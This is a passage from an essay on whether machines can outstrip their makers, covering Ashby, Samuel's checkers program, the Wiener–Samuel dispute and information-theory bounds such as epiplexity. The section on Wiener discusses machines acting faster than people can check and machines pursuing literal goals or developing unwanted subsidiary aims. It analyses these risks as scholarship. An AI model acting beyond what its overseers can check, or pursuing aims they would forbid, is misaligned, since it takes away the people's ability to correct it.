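Ashby expected critics to say that the search would take too long to be useful, and he devotes the second half of *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* to this objection. He considers a chess position with ten men on each side, each of which can move to about six squares. He estimates that a machine trying a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to find the best next two moves.

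Ashby's figure would be right only if all ten men moved on every turn. A chess player moves one man at a time and has about 60 options here. Two moves by each side therefore give 60⁴ possibilities, or about 13 million, and the same machine could try them all in 13 seconds. Ashby was arguing that crude estimates exaggerate the time a search will take, so the mistake, if anything, helps his case.

His other example is sound. Suppose an answer has 1,000 components and each can take 100 values. There are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and trying them all at one a second would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years. Trying a million every microsecond would reduce the exponent by only 12. But if each component can be tested separately, the search needs at most 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one a second. In general, n components with k values each need up to kⁿ trials if they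 must be tested together and kn if they can be tested separately.

A test that rules out half the remaining possibilities each time is faster still. Ashby imagines searching for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he takes to contain about 10⁷³ atoms. Halving the candidates with each test would find it in about 243 tests, or just over four minutes at one test a second. For the answer with 1,000 components, about 6,644 yes-or-no tests would be enough.

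The number of tries a search needs depends on what each try reveals. A lock with four dials of ten digits each can take 10,000 tries if it only opens or stays shut, but at most 40 if each dial clicks at the right digit. Ashby thought that something like these clicks is usually available in the world, because most things affect only a few others. For example, turning a page of a book doesn't change the lights or move the table.

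This is less convincing for the social and economic problems he most wanted to solve. Two of the components he mentions are the best ratio of coal to oil production and the best level of investment in heavy industry, and each surely depends on the other. He thought such systems often break up into parts that can be dealt with separately, at least for a while, but admitted that nobody had adequately explored this.

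He also suggests searching in a model rather than in the real system. The astronomers Leverrier and Adams searched for Neptune with pencil and paper and found it in a few months, when a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. It helps, too, if small changes in a design make small changes in its quality, since a searcher can then often head straight for the best one. (Ashby thought chess a misleading test of a mechanical brain partly because moving a rook by one square can change the value of a position abruptly.)

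Past experience also shortens a search by showing where a solution is unlikely to be. What people already know can therefore help a machine without determining what it finds. Ashby concluded only that the possibility of the method's working was "still open", as he had no working machine to support a stronger claim.

### Whether intelligence is conserved

The perpetual-motion comparison works only if intelligence behaves like energy, which a system has less of after giving some away. Intelligence doesn't seem to work like this. A teacher who explains a proof still understands it, and copying a program leaves the original unchanged. The secretary can also use the same directory again tomorrow, unlike coal, which burns only once.

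Selection is the closest thing to energy in Ashby's account, but a machine doesn't contain a fixed amount of selection. In an exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. If the stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each at one of ten intensities, the answer is nearly 50,000 bits. If the Queen chooses it from three designs, the answer is 1.6 bits. Both answers are correct because they measure different choices, and neither is an amount of design in the stamp. So we can't ask whether a machine contains more design than its maker put in without saying what the alternatives were.

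It can also be impossible to say how much of the design is the designer's. According to an entry in the index to Ashby's journal, at ashby.info, a designer who is partly responsible for a machine can claim a definite fraction of the credit only if no variety is lost between his choices and the result. Variety is lost when several different choices would have led to the same machine, and the fraction then has no clear meaning.

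The rule about adding up stages is also weaker than a conservation law, because it only sets a maximum. If two people each rule out the black cards in a pack, they have made two 1-bit selections but narrowed the pack by only 1 bit. The rule does imply that a machine can't keep gaining information about the world without taking in something that bears on it, but it doesn't limit how much the machine can gain from outside. People later disputed whether a language model that learns only from its own output deteriorates.

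The best candidate for a learning machine's equivalent of coal is test results the designer couldn't have predicted, such as the movement of the homeostat's needles or an opponent's reply in chess. Random variation is abundant, but for Bigelow's reason it isn't enough on its own. Electricity is necessary, but it powers bad searches as well as good ones. When the answer already follows from known rules, as in arithmetic, computing time has a similar role to coal. Other people's knowledge, such as a telephone directory, can also serve, but then the machine may exceed its designer without exceeding humanity.

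A defender of the ceiling claim can reply that the designer still chooses the test, and this does limit the machine. The homeostat has no way to reject centred needles as a poor goal, and a machine with a bad test will accept bad answers. But the limit is on which problems the machine solves, and it might still solve those problems better than anyone alive. Ashby's answer doesn't apply to Landgrebe and Smith's argument, because they use the perpetual-motion comparison for a different purpose.

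### Evolution

Ashby's account seems to lead to a regress, because getting a machine with the desired properties takes a selector, and something must have produced that selector. He answers that the process started with natural selection. Organisms that keep their food, water and temperature within safe limits tend to survive, so over a long time good regulators appear without anyone making them. Some of these regulators, such as human beings, then make others. He adds that when one regulator makes another, the capacity of the second "is not bounded by" that of the first.

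Evolution is a better counterexample to the ceiling claim than any machine of the 1950s, because natural selection produced human intelligence without having any understanding itself. If nothing could be more intelligent than its source, people could have come only from something at least as intelligent as they are. Some people believe this, and Conant points out that the Argument from Design for the existence of God rests on the same supposedly self-evident principle. But anyone who accepts that unguided evolution produced human intelligence must reject the principle, and needs some other reason to think that machines can't exceed the people who make them.

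Ashby saw "the closest formal similarity" between Darwinian selection and his own method. The editor's introduction to a reprint of his later paper, *Principles of the Self-Organizing System*, also compares the homeostat's random resetting to mutation. Mutations occur whether or not they will be useful, so they add no information about the environment, as Bigelow said of random motion; that information comes from survival and reproduction. The same kind of selection would determine which random changes lasted among the descendants of von Neumann's self-reproducing machine.

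We can't infer from evolution how long a machine would need. Evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms to produce human intelligence. An engineer can start from existing knowledge and run trials in a fast model, so a machine might need far less time. However, the engineer also has to specify what counts as success, which nobody had to do for evolution.

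## Samuel's checkers program and his dispute with Wiener, 1959–1966

Ashby thought a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, but he had no working machine to prove it. Arthur Samuel of IBM had one for checkers (draughts). He worked on it in his spare time and by 1955 had a version that could learn. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who programmed it. A year later he told the mathematician Norbert Wiener, author of *Cybernetics*, that nothing comes out of a machine unless it has been put in.

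### How the program played and learned

A complete search of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. Samuel calculated that a machine trying three every nanosecond would need 10²¹ centuries. His program therefore looked only a limited number of moves ahead, at least three (counting each side's moves separately) and up to 20 if captures were pending.

The program scored each position at the end of this search and worked backwards, assuming it would always choose the highest score and its opponent the lowest. Suppose one move allows replies worth +15 and −5, and another allows replies worth +7 and +3. The program picks the second, because a sensible opponent would answer the first move with the reply worth −5.

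The score was a weighted sum:

score = w₀ × (piece advantage) + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Each x measures a feature of the position, such as control of the centre or the number of squares a side can move to. The size of its weight, w, reflects how much the feature matters, and the sign shows whether the feature is good or bad.

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions from its games along with the scores it had worked out by looking ahead. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a position whose stored score already covered three further moves, it was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could then store the six-move score and build on that in a later game. With about 53,000 stored positions, the program played the opening very well, but overall it was only a "rather better-than-average novice". Samuel thought it would need at least 20 times as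 many positions to improve its middle game significantly.

In the other kind of learning, which he called generalization, the program adjusted the weights. It usually did this by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha could change its weights after every move. Alpha compared the score it had given a position with the score it got by looking ahead on its next turn. If the earlier score was +4 and the later one +10, the earlier one had probably been too low, so Alpha gave more weight to features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. When Alpha won, the program copied its weights to Beta. After Alpha lost three games, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, in case it was stuck with weights that no small change would improve.

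This looks circular, since Alpha used its own scores to correct its own scores. Samuel recognised the difficulty and replied that the quality of the scoring matters less the further ahead the program looks. If Alpha finds a forced win, for example, it can correct the earlier score without estimating anything. But a program could make all its scores agree by measuring something irrelevant that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Samuel prevented this by requiring the score to include piece advantage.

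In the first test, Alpha began with 16 arbitrarily chosen features, all weighted equally. Its play in the first seven games was extremely poor. In games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable", and by the 28th game it was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player". The learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. Even after 28 games, it hadn't learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel then changed the procedure, and the learning was much more stable in a second series of games.

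These amateurs' opinions are weaker evidence than a long series of scored games would have been. The claim that the program outplayed Samuel is still believable, partly because he called himself "not a very good checker player". Burck (1964) reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that the program consistently beat him by 1964.

### What Samuel supplied and what the program found

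| | Samuel supplied | The program found |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Leave the opponent unable to move, and meanwhile stay ahead in pieces | Nothing |
| Features | A list of 38, besides piece advantage | Which 16 to use at a time |
| Score | A weighted sum | The sign and size of each weight, except for piece advantage |
| Stored positions | A method of filing and discarding them | The positions worth keeping, and their scores |

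After 42 games of the second series, the program gave the most weight to a feature that combined mobility with control of the centre. Samuel hadn't specified that this feature should matter most. He had decided not to give the program standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play, and in self-play it had no human games to copy. It found the weights by working out some of the consequences of the rules.

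A defender of the ceiling claim can reply that the list of features contained a good deal of human knowledge. Many of the features were loosely related to ideas checkers experts use, although Samuel had found others more or less by accident. So the program could beat Samuel without beating everyone whose knowledge had gone into it. But nobody had given the program the right weights, so the list wasn't like Ashby's telephone directory, which already contains the right number.

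### Its record against strong players

The program's best-known win was over Robert Nealey in 1962. IBM's *Research News* described Nealey as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a much less flattering account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who points out that Nealey didn't win the state title until 1966 and that no recognised master had ever won it.

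Schaeffer analysed the game with a later checkers program, Chinook. The position was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he moved the last man guarding his back row and let the program get a king. The program later blundered badly and gave Nealey a chance to draw, but he missed it. In a six-game rematch by post, Nealey won one game and drew five.

The program did worse against the world champion, Walter Hellman. Samuel reports in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that Hellman won all four games he played against it by mail in 1965 but drew a hurried game across the board. Schaeffer puts the match in 1966 and says the program lost all eight of its games, four to Hellman and four to his challenger, Derek Oldbury. By either account, the program played better than its designer but not as well as the best living experts.

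Samuel blamed the list of features for much of this. Learning by generalization was quick at first, but it soon approached a plateau because the "man-generated" list was inadequate. He had consulted some of the best players in the world, but they couldn't put most of what they knew into words, least of all words he could turn into a program. He also had no effective way for the program to invent features of its own, and said in 1967 that he had made no progress on this. (Programs that learned without human features came much later.)

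So what people put into the program did limit it, as the ceiling claim implies. But the limit was well above Samuel's own play. The ceiling claim is true only if the limit is no higher than human ability, and a list of features does not guarantee that.

The weighted sum was another limit that Samuel had supplied. A sum can't express the fact that a feature may be valuable only when another is present, so he also tried "signature tables", which scored combinations of features. He trained both versions on recorded games, mostly between masters, using the same 27 features. For each position he counted the alternatives that a version rated below the recorded move, L, and those it rated equal or higher, H, and calculated

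C = (L − H)/(L + H)

The weighted sum levelled off at C = 0.26, meaning it ranked the recorded move above 63% of the alternatives. The tables reached 0.48, or 74%. Changing the form of the score therefore raised the limit without any new features.

This improvement didn't make the program a master. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, an epilogue he drafted in 1980, Samuel writes that even non-masters found weaknesses in the version with tables and led it into positions it played very badly. He calls the program's success at learning "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign the method had much merit.

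### Wiener's thesis

Wiener took the checkers programs as evidence that machines can be original. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. People often concluded from this view that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, and so dismissed the dangers.

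Wiener reported that checkers programs could become markedly better than their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of playing and instruction. He accepted that the features the programs considered might be rigid, but thought the programs were still original in their tactics and even in how they weighted those features. He concluded that their makers did not have completely effective control over them. This conclusion is hasty, since losing to a program at checkers doesn't prevent anyone from switching it off.

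Wiener's argument about speed is better. He grants that people may be able to understand anything a machine does, but says they may not understand it until long after the machine has finished. The power to stop the machine is then of little use, because nobody knows in time that they should. He compares this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient may have sound muscles but can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position.

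Wiener also worried about machines that pursue their goals literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with bottles he can't sell before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on a war game might win on points but destroy the country it was meant to defend, if the game's rules for victory don't match what the country wants.

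### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* that September, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, doesn't work by magic and "does not possess a will", and that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by following the programmer's rules.

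This is consistent with Samuel's having written a program to beat himself, because he was using "put in" in the broad sense. In that sense, he had put in the winning weights just as a calculator's designer puts in every sum. He was denying that the machine had aims of its own, not that it could be more skilful than he was.

Samuel's 1959 paper illustrates the difference between skill and aims. He described the sign of the piece-advantage term as one of the instructions that define the machine's task. If he reversed the sign, the program would play to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at this "give-away" game. The same learning method can therefore serve opposite aims, and no amount of practice would lead the program to change its aim.

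According to Burck, Samuel likewise insisted that his program beat him without using any information or technique that people couldn't know. He attributed its wins to its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it carry out in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years.

### Whether the reply answers Wiener

Samuel's reply doesn't weaken the claim that machines can exceed their designers in skill, which his own results support. It is more effective against Wiener's comparison of an intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who dominates his Roman master. A slave has interests of his own before anyone gives him orders, and Wiener doesn't show that a machine would have any.

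Wiener's other examples don't depend on a machine having a will. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked, but he asked for the wrong thing. Samuel's view that the machine's intentions all come from the programmer doesn't remove this danger, because Wiener is describing what happens when the programmer's instructions are bad. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", a human failing.

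Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" can cause trouble too. He never told Alpha to favour the combination of mobility and central control that it came to weight most heavily. That did no harm in checkers, but a programmer could easily give a machine an aim he approves of and have it develop a subsidiary aim he would have forbidden. Samuel's account of speed also supports Wiener's argument. If a person needs years to repeat an analysis that the machine does in seconds, nobody can check the machine's reasoning in full before it acts.

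Samuel's reply also depends on a view about people. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon would have accepted the second option. Burck reports that they thought people were no more or less determinate than computers, since their genes program them at birth and their experience shapes them after that. If they were right, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is as true of Samuel as of his program, so it can't show that only Samuel has a will.

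Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) calls Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and points to the computer's large contribution to human progress. But Wiener had expected the danger to grow as machines became more capable, so the benefits of computers up to 1981 don't settle whether he was right.

By 1964 Samuel was also arguing something closer to the ceiling claim. He told Burck that people must be smarter than their machines to make machines that appear smarter than people. He allowed for one apparent exception, an independently acting machine as complex as the brain, but thought it about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

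Samuel's own program doesn't fit the claim very well. He understood how to make a machine adjust its weights, but he didn't understand checkers well enough to beat the program. He could reply that understanding how to learn is a higher kind of understanding than skill at checkers. But he would still need to explain why a maker must always have more of this higher understanding than the machine, and Ashby's example of natural selection counts against that.

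## Theorems that processing adds no information, and what they leave open

Samuel gave no proof of his claim that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone has put it in. Several theorems in information theory resemble such a proof, and they are the best formal support for the ceiling claim. They identify quantities that don't increase when a machine processes what it already has. In these theorems, data and instructions count as inputs but computing time does not, and much of the argument over their relevance is about that omission.

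### The data processing inequality

Mutual information, written I(X;W), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. Suppose W is some fact about the world, X is data about it, and Y is whatever a machine works out from X. The machine may use random numbers, but it has no other access to W. The data processing inequality then holds:

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

To prove it, count the information that X and Y together carry about W in two ways:

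I(X,Y;W) = I(X;W) + I(Y;W|X) = I(Y;W) + I(X;W|Y)

The term I(Y;W|X) is the information Y adds about W for someone who already knows X. It is zero, because Y depends on W only through X. So I(X;W) = I(Y;W) + I(X;W|Y). Since the last term can't be negative, I(Y;W) can't be larger than I(X;W).

For example, let W be the result of a fair coin toss, which is 1 bit. A clerk writes it down and gets it wrong 10% of the time. If the chance of error is p, the uncertainty left is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and h(0.1) is 0.47, so the copy carries 0.53 bits about the toss. A second clerk copies the first clerk's note with the same error rate. The new note is wrong 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), and it carries only 0.32 bits. Processing the second note cannot recover the information lost in copying. Hector Zenil later made a similar argument from the inequality against self-improvement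 in language models.

The result is different if several clerks each copy from the coin directly. If someone reads three independent notes, each with a 10% error rate, and goes with the majority, they are wrong only 2.8% of the time. The inequality still holds, because the three notes together carry more information than any one of them. So the limit for a machine that learns from many people is all the information they supplied together, which can be much more than any one of them knew.

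A machine can exceed this limit if it looks at the coin or runs an experiment that depends on W. Y then no longer depends on W only through X, so the term that was zero in the proof may be positive.

*Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) gives a version of the inequality for decisions. Adding noise to the results of an experiment can't lower the Bayes risk, which is the average loss of someone who makes the best possible use of the results. Anyone with the clean results could add the noise themselves and then do whatever they would have done with the noisy ones, so their best option is at least as good. The paper extends the argument to people who may use only certain decision rules, such as fair ones, but leaves limits on computation to future work.

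"The best possible use" is a strong assumption. Engineers often clean up a noisy picture before a program classifies it, although cleaning can't add information about what the picture shows. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, show that such processing never helps a classifier that uses the true probabilities. They then study a classifier that has to learn from examples, which come from two overlapping clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. It estimates the centre of each cloud from N examples and assigns every new point to the nearer centre. They prove that for any finite N, some way of reducing the number of dimensions lowers the error rate.

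The effect can be large. With 10,000 dimensions, ten examples from each cloud, and centres four standard deviations apart, the classifier gets about 43% of new points wrong on Turgeman and Tirer's formula, which is hardly better than guessing. After a suitable reduction to 100 dimensions, it gets about 10% wrong. (A classifier that knew the true centres would get 2.3% wrong in both cases.) The reduction adds no information about which cloud a point came from, but it makes the existing information much easier to use. It must preserve the direction that separates the clouds, and their method needs a large supply of unlabelled examples to learn this direction.

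### Kolmogorov complexity and Levin's conservation law

Mutual information is defined over the probabilities of different outcomes, so it is awkward to apply to a single book or the rules of a game. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem by measuring individual strings. The complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros and the first million digits of π both have low complexity, because short programs can output them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits.

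For any computable operation f, there is a bound like the data processing inequality:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + constant

The bound holds because one program for f(x) consists of the shortest program for x, the shortest program for f, and a few instructions that feed the output of the first into the second. The length of these instructions is the constant in the bound, and it is the same for every x and f. If a machine's program and data total a million bits, any result it computes from them has a complexity of at most about a million bits.

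This gives von Neumann's worry about machines that build machines a precise form. A maker can't produce, by calculation alone, something whose shortest description is much longer than the maker's own. It can still produce something equally complex, as his self-reproducing machine does.

The bound is weak support for the ceiling claim because complexity in this sense isn't intelligence. Random noise has the highest complexity, so a machine connected to Ashby's noisy vacuum tube could output strings of ever greater complexity without becoming more intelligent.

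The bound also applies only to an output that someone has singled out. Given enough time, a few lines of code can print every possible string of 10,000 characters, including proofs that nobody has found. But as with Ashby's air molecules, someone still has to select a string, and for most strings, specifying the position in the list takes about as many bits as the string itself.

Nobody can use the bound to show that a particular human idea is too complex for a particular machine, either, unless the machine is very simple. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that every formal system has a number L such that the system can't prove that any specific string has complexity above L. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), L is often no more than a few thousand, while the largest AI models store terabytes.

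The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined the two approaches. He defined the information that two individual strings share as

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

The information that x shares with y is the length saved by describing them together instead of separately. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, proves that processing x can't increase this shared information by more than a constant that depends on the procedure. He compares this to questioning a witness under torture, writing that "torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime".

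His law also covers chance. If a machine adds a random string z to what it has, z might happen to contain part of y. But the average of 2 to the power I((x,z):y) is at most a constant times 2 to the power I(x:y), so the probability of gaining k bits by luck is at most about 2⁻ᵏ. For 20 bits, that is at most about one in a million. This is a more exact version of Bigelow's objection to Ashby that random motion adds no information.

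Levin also proposes a physical principle, the independence postulate, which he supports with his theorems but doesn't claim to prove. Some sequences have a short mathematical definition but can't be generated by any short program, such as the list of all true statements of arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰ symbols. According to the postulate, no physical process that we can refer to briefly yields more than a negligible amount of information about such a sequence. His example of a physical sequence is the library of all mathematical publications.

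The library's many true statements of arithmetic add very little information, because mathematicians derive theorems from a small stock of axioms, and a short program could derive them too. If the postulate is right, it also limits the people who wrote the library, and it gives no reason to think that their limit is higher than a machine's.

### No free lunch

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready showed that any two search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, provided neither tests the same option twice.

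A small case shows why. Three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, which makes eight possible arrangements, and you want to find a 1. Whichever box you open first, it contains a 1 in four of the eight arrangements. If it contains a 0, four arrangements are left, and whichever box you open next contains a 1 in two of them. The boxes you have opened give no information about the rest, so no rule for choosing the next box is better than another. The same reasoning applies to a million boxes and to any number of possible values. On average across all arrangements, a method that moves towards better results finds the highest value no faster than one that moves towards worse results.

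William Dembski, a mathematician known for defending intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks drew a stronger conclusion in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009). If a blind search finds its target with probability p and a better method finds it with probability q, they call log₂(q/p) the method's active information. They argue that a search can succeed only if something has supplied this information in advance.

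One of Dembski and Marks's examples is a program that Richard Dawkins wrote to illustrate natural selection. It starts with 28 random characters and reaches the line "Methinks it is like a weasel" after a few dozen generations. With 27 possible characters in each position, a blind guess has one chance in 27²⁸ of being right, which makes the difficulty of the problem 133 bits. The program succeeds because it compares each attempt with the target phrase, which Dawkins had typed in. In this case, Dembski and Marks are plainly right about where the information came from.

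In *The Search for a Search* (2010), they also deny that a machine could escape by searching for a good search method. Suppose that the available methods, on average, do no better than a blind search with success rate p. Then at most a fraction p/q of them can have a success rate of q or more, since otherwise the average would be above p. If p is one in a million and q is a half, at most two methods in a million are that good. The chance of finding one blindly is therefore at most two in a million, which is equivalent to at least 18.9 bits, and 18.9 bits is also the active information that a method with a success rate of a half provides.

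The usual reply is that real problems aren't drawn uniformly from all possible ones. A thousand boxes have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements, and fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ of these can be described in fewer than 900 bits, so a uniform average is taken almost entirely over arrangements with little or no pattern. The world has a lot of pattern. For example, places a metre apart usually have about the same temperature, and a slightly thicker wing usually flies much like the original. Methods that exploit such regularities do better than blind search on most problems people care about, and worse on patternless problems that hardly ever come up. Wolpert and Macready themselves took their theorem as a reason to fit the method to the problem.

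Dembski and Marks can respond that the regularity is then the information supplied in advance. I think this is fair, except that the machine's makers needn't be the ones who supply it. An engineer who lets a program test wing shapes in a wind tunnel has to expect that similar shapes will perform similarly, but she doesn't have to know which shape is best. Active information would have the same value if the program instead compared each shape with an answer she had typed in, because it measures how much a method improves on blind search, regardless of where the improvement came from. The ceiling claim requires the improvement to have come from people.

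In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready found that the theorem also fails when a machine improves through self-play to produce a champion that will face later opponents. Some methods of choosing the champion are better than others, even averaged over all possible games.

### Containing an answer and being able to use it

The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine whether White can force a win and which moves are best in every position. A program that finds those moves fits on a second page. It follows every line of play to the end of the game and then works backwards, as Samuel's program did from a few moves ahead. So a complete table of best moves has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, though it would be far too large to print. In Shannon's terms, the table contains zero bits of information for anyone who knows the rules.

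Yet nobody can tell the best moves just by reading the rules. There are more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, and a machine that checked a billion of them a second would need over 10²³ years to get through them all. The theorems don't commit the fallacy Turing described, but they apply to an observer who can work out consequences without time or effort. By their measure, a grandmaster knows no more about the game than a child who has read the rules, apart from her opponents' habits.

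The theorems are hard to use against machines in particular, because they apply equally to human thinking. If they showed that a computer can't get from the rules of chess to strong play by calculating, they would also show that a mathematician can't learn anything by thinking. A mathematician who spends ten years proving a result from axioms she already accepted has gained no information in the theorems' sense. The sensible conclusion is that a person or a machine can become much more capable without gaining this kind of information.

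Levin mostly ignores running time in his paper, but a short section on it gives an example of the gap. He defines a quantity, Kt, as the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time. For any problem where a program can quickly check a proposed answer, he writes, trying candidates in order of increasing Kt finds an answer as fast as the best possible method does, up to a constant factor.

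The procedure is short and contains nothing about any particular problem. In principle it would find proofs and break codes. But the constant factor by which it is slower than the best method roughly doubles with every extra bit in that method's program. If the best method takes 1,000 bits to write down, the general procedure could be slower by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. Knowing that a machine "contains" an answer in this way is therefore almost no help.

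### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues tried to measure what an observer with limited computing power can learn. They begin with three statements that standard information theory supports and practice seems to contradict:

- Deterministic processing can't increase information. But people discover new mathematics by reasoning from axioms, and programs learn sophisticated strategies by playing against themselves.
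- The order of the data makes no difference to how much information it contains. But multiplying two primes is easy and recovering them from the product is hard, and language models predict English better from left to right than from right to left.
- A model trained to predict data can at best match the process that produced it. They note that someone could reasonably infer from this that a model pretrained on human data can't surpass human intelligence.

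Their explanation is that the standard theory assumes unlimited computation and lumps together patterns and noise. To separate them, they consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data X and runs within a time limit T. They choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. A longer program lowers the total only if it saves more bits in the second term than it adds to the first. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, S_T(X), which measures the structure that the observer can find, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what still looks random to the observer.

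A thousand coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and about 1,000 bits of time-bounded entropy, because no program predicts them better than a very short one that gives every sequence the same probability. The sequence 010101… has very little of either, while text has a lot of both.

These quantities can increase under deterministic processing. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no reasonably fast program can tell from true randomness. If it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output still has only 256 bits of Shannon entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output has nearly a million bits of entropy for an observer with a realistic time limit and no access to the seed. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. The new bits are all noise and the output has hardly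 any epiplexity, so this example doesn't threaten the ceiling claim.

#### Cellular automata

The paper's main experiment on structure uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives the new value for each of the eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules.

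Finzi and colleagues ran each of three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells. They trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict the last row from the first, and estimated the epiplexity for a test set of 100 million cells.

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out and the row has only shifted sideways, so the networks learned to predict it almost immediately, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Rule 30 produces a row that looks random. The networks made no progress on it however long they trained, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and there was no epiplexity. Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide. The networks kept improving slowly as they trained, and epiplexity was high.

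The three generating programs are equally short, take equally long to run, and differ only in an eight-bit number, yet one gave the networks far more to learn than the others. So computation can produce learnable structure from very little input, but most of its results may be trivial or useless, and you can't tell from the computing time which you will get.

#### Hidden cells and reversed chess games

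Another experiment bears on the third statement, that a model can't learn more than the process behind its data. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and hid the first 0 to 5 cells of the starting row from the network. This data is easy to produce by running the rule and deleting a few cells, but to predict the result well, the network has to work out what the hidden cells might have been.

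When h is 5, there are 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. The prediction error fell to the theoretical minimum of h bits, so the networks learned to make the inference as well as possible. The computation needed to reach that minimum grew exponentially with h, as you would expect if a network tests every possibility and rules out those that don't fit. The estimated epiplexity also rose with h. The networks had learned to reason backwards, which the generating program couldn't do.

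The paper compares this to a detective story. A novelist can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name before the detective reveals it has to solve the case. As with Brahe's journal, predicting the data takes an ability that wasn't needed to produce them, and in this experiment the networks acquired it. But the problem was small enough to check exhaustively, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on human writing will do the same.

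They also tested whether order matters, using chess games from the website Lichess. One group of models was given the moves followed by the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. Another was given the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The games were the same, but the second order had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity.

After further training on 50,000 examples, models from both groups did equally well on chess puzzles. But the models trained on the harder order, which put the final position first, were significantly more accurate at sorting positions into nine bands by which side was ahead and by how much. Rearranging the data changed what the models could later do with it, though it added no new games and no human knowledge of chess apart from the idea of rearranging the data.

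#### Limits of the measure

Epiplexity depends on the observer, and more computing power can make it fall. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let some networks write out 15 intermediate rows on the way to the 64th step. With little computing power, the networks that predicted that step directly did better, and their epiplexity rose as they presumably learned more about the travelling patterns. Above a certain computing budget, the networks that wrote out the intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably found the rule itself and could run it.

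High epiplexity can therefore reflect an observer's limits. A short program could play perfect chess, but it would take far too long to run. AlphaZero, which learned from self-play alone, needed networks with tens of millions of parameters partly because it didn't have that much time. Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, gives the example of a simulated financial crisis. A risk model may learn a lot from the simulated prices, but if it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices can fall sharply.

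Epiplexity also doesn't measure intelligence, or even usefulness. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model may learn a great deal of structure that is irrelevant to the task it is later given. For example, what a network learns in mastering rule 54 may not help it with other tasks.

The theory is also much weaker than the experiments. The paper proves, on standard cryptographic assumptions, that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. For a million bits, this guarantees something on the order of 20 bits, a tiny fraction of what a language model seems to absorb. The paper suggests that data can probably have far more epiplexity than the size of the program that generated them would imply, but it doesn't prove this.

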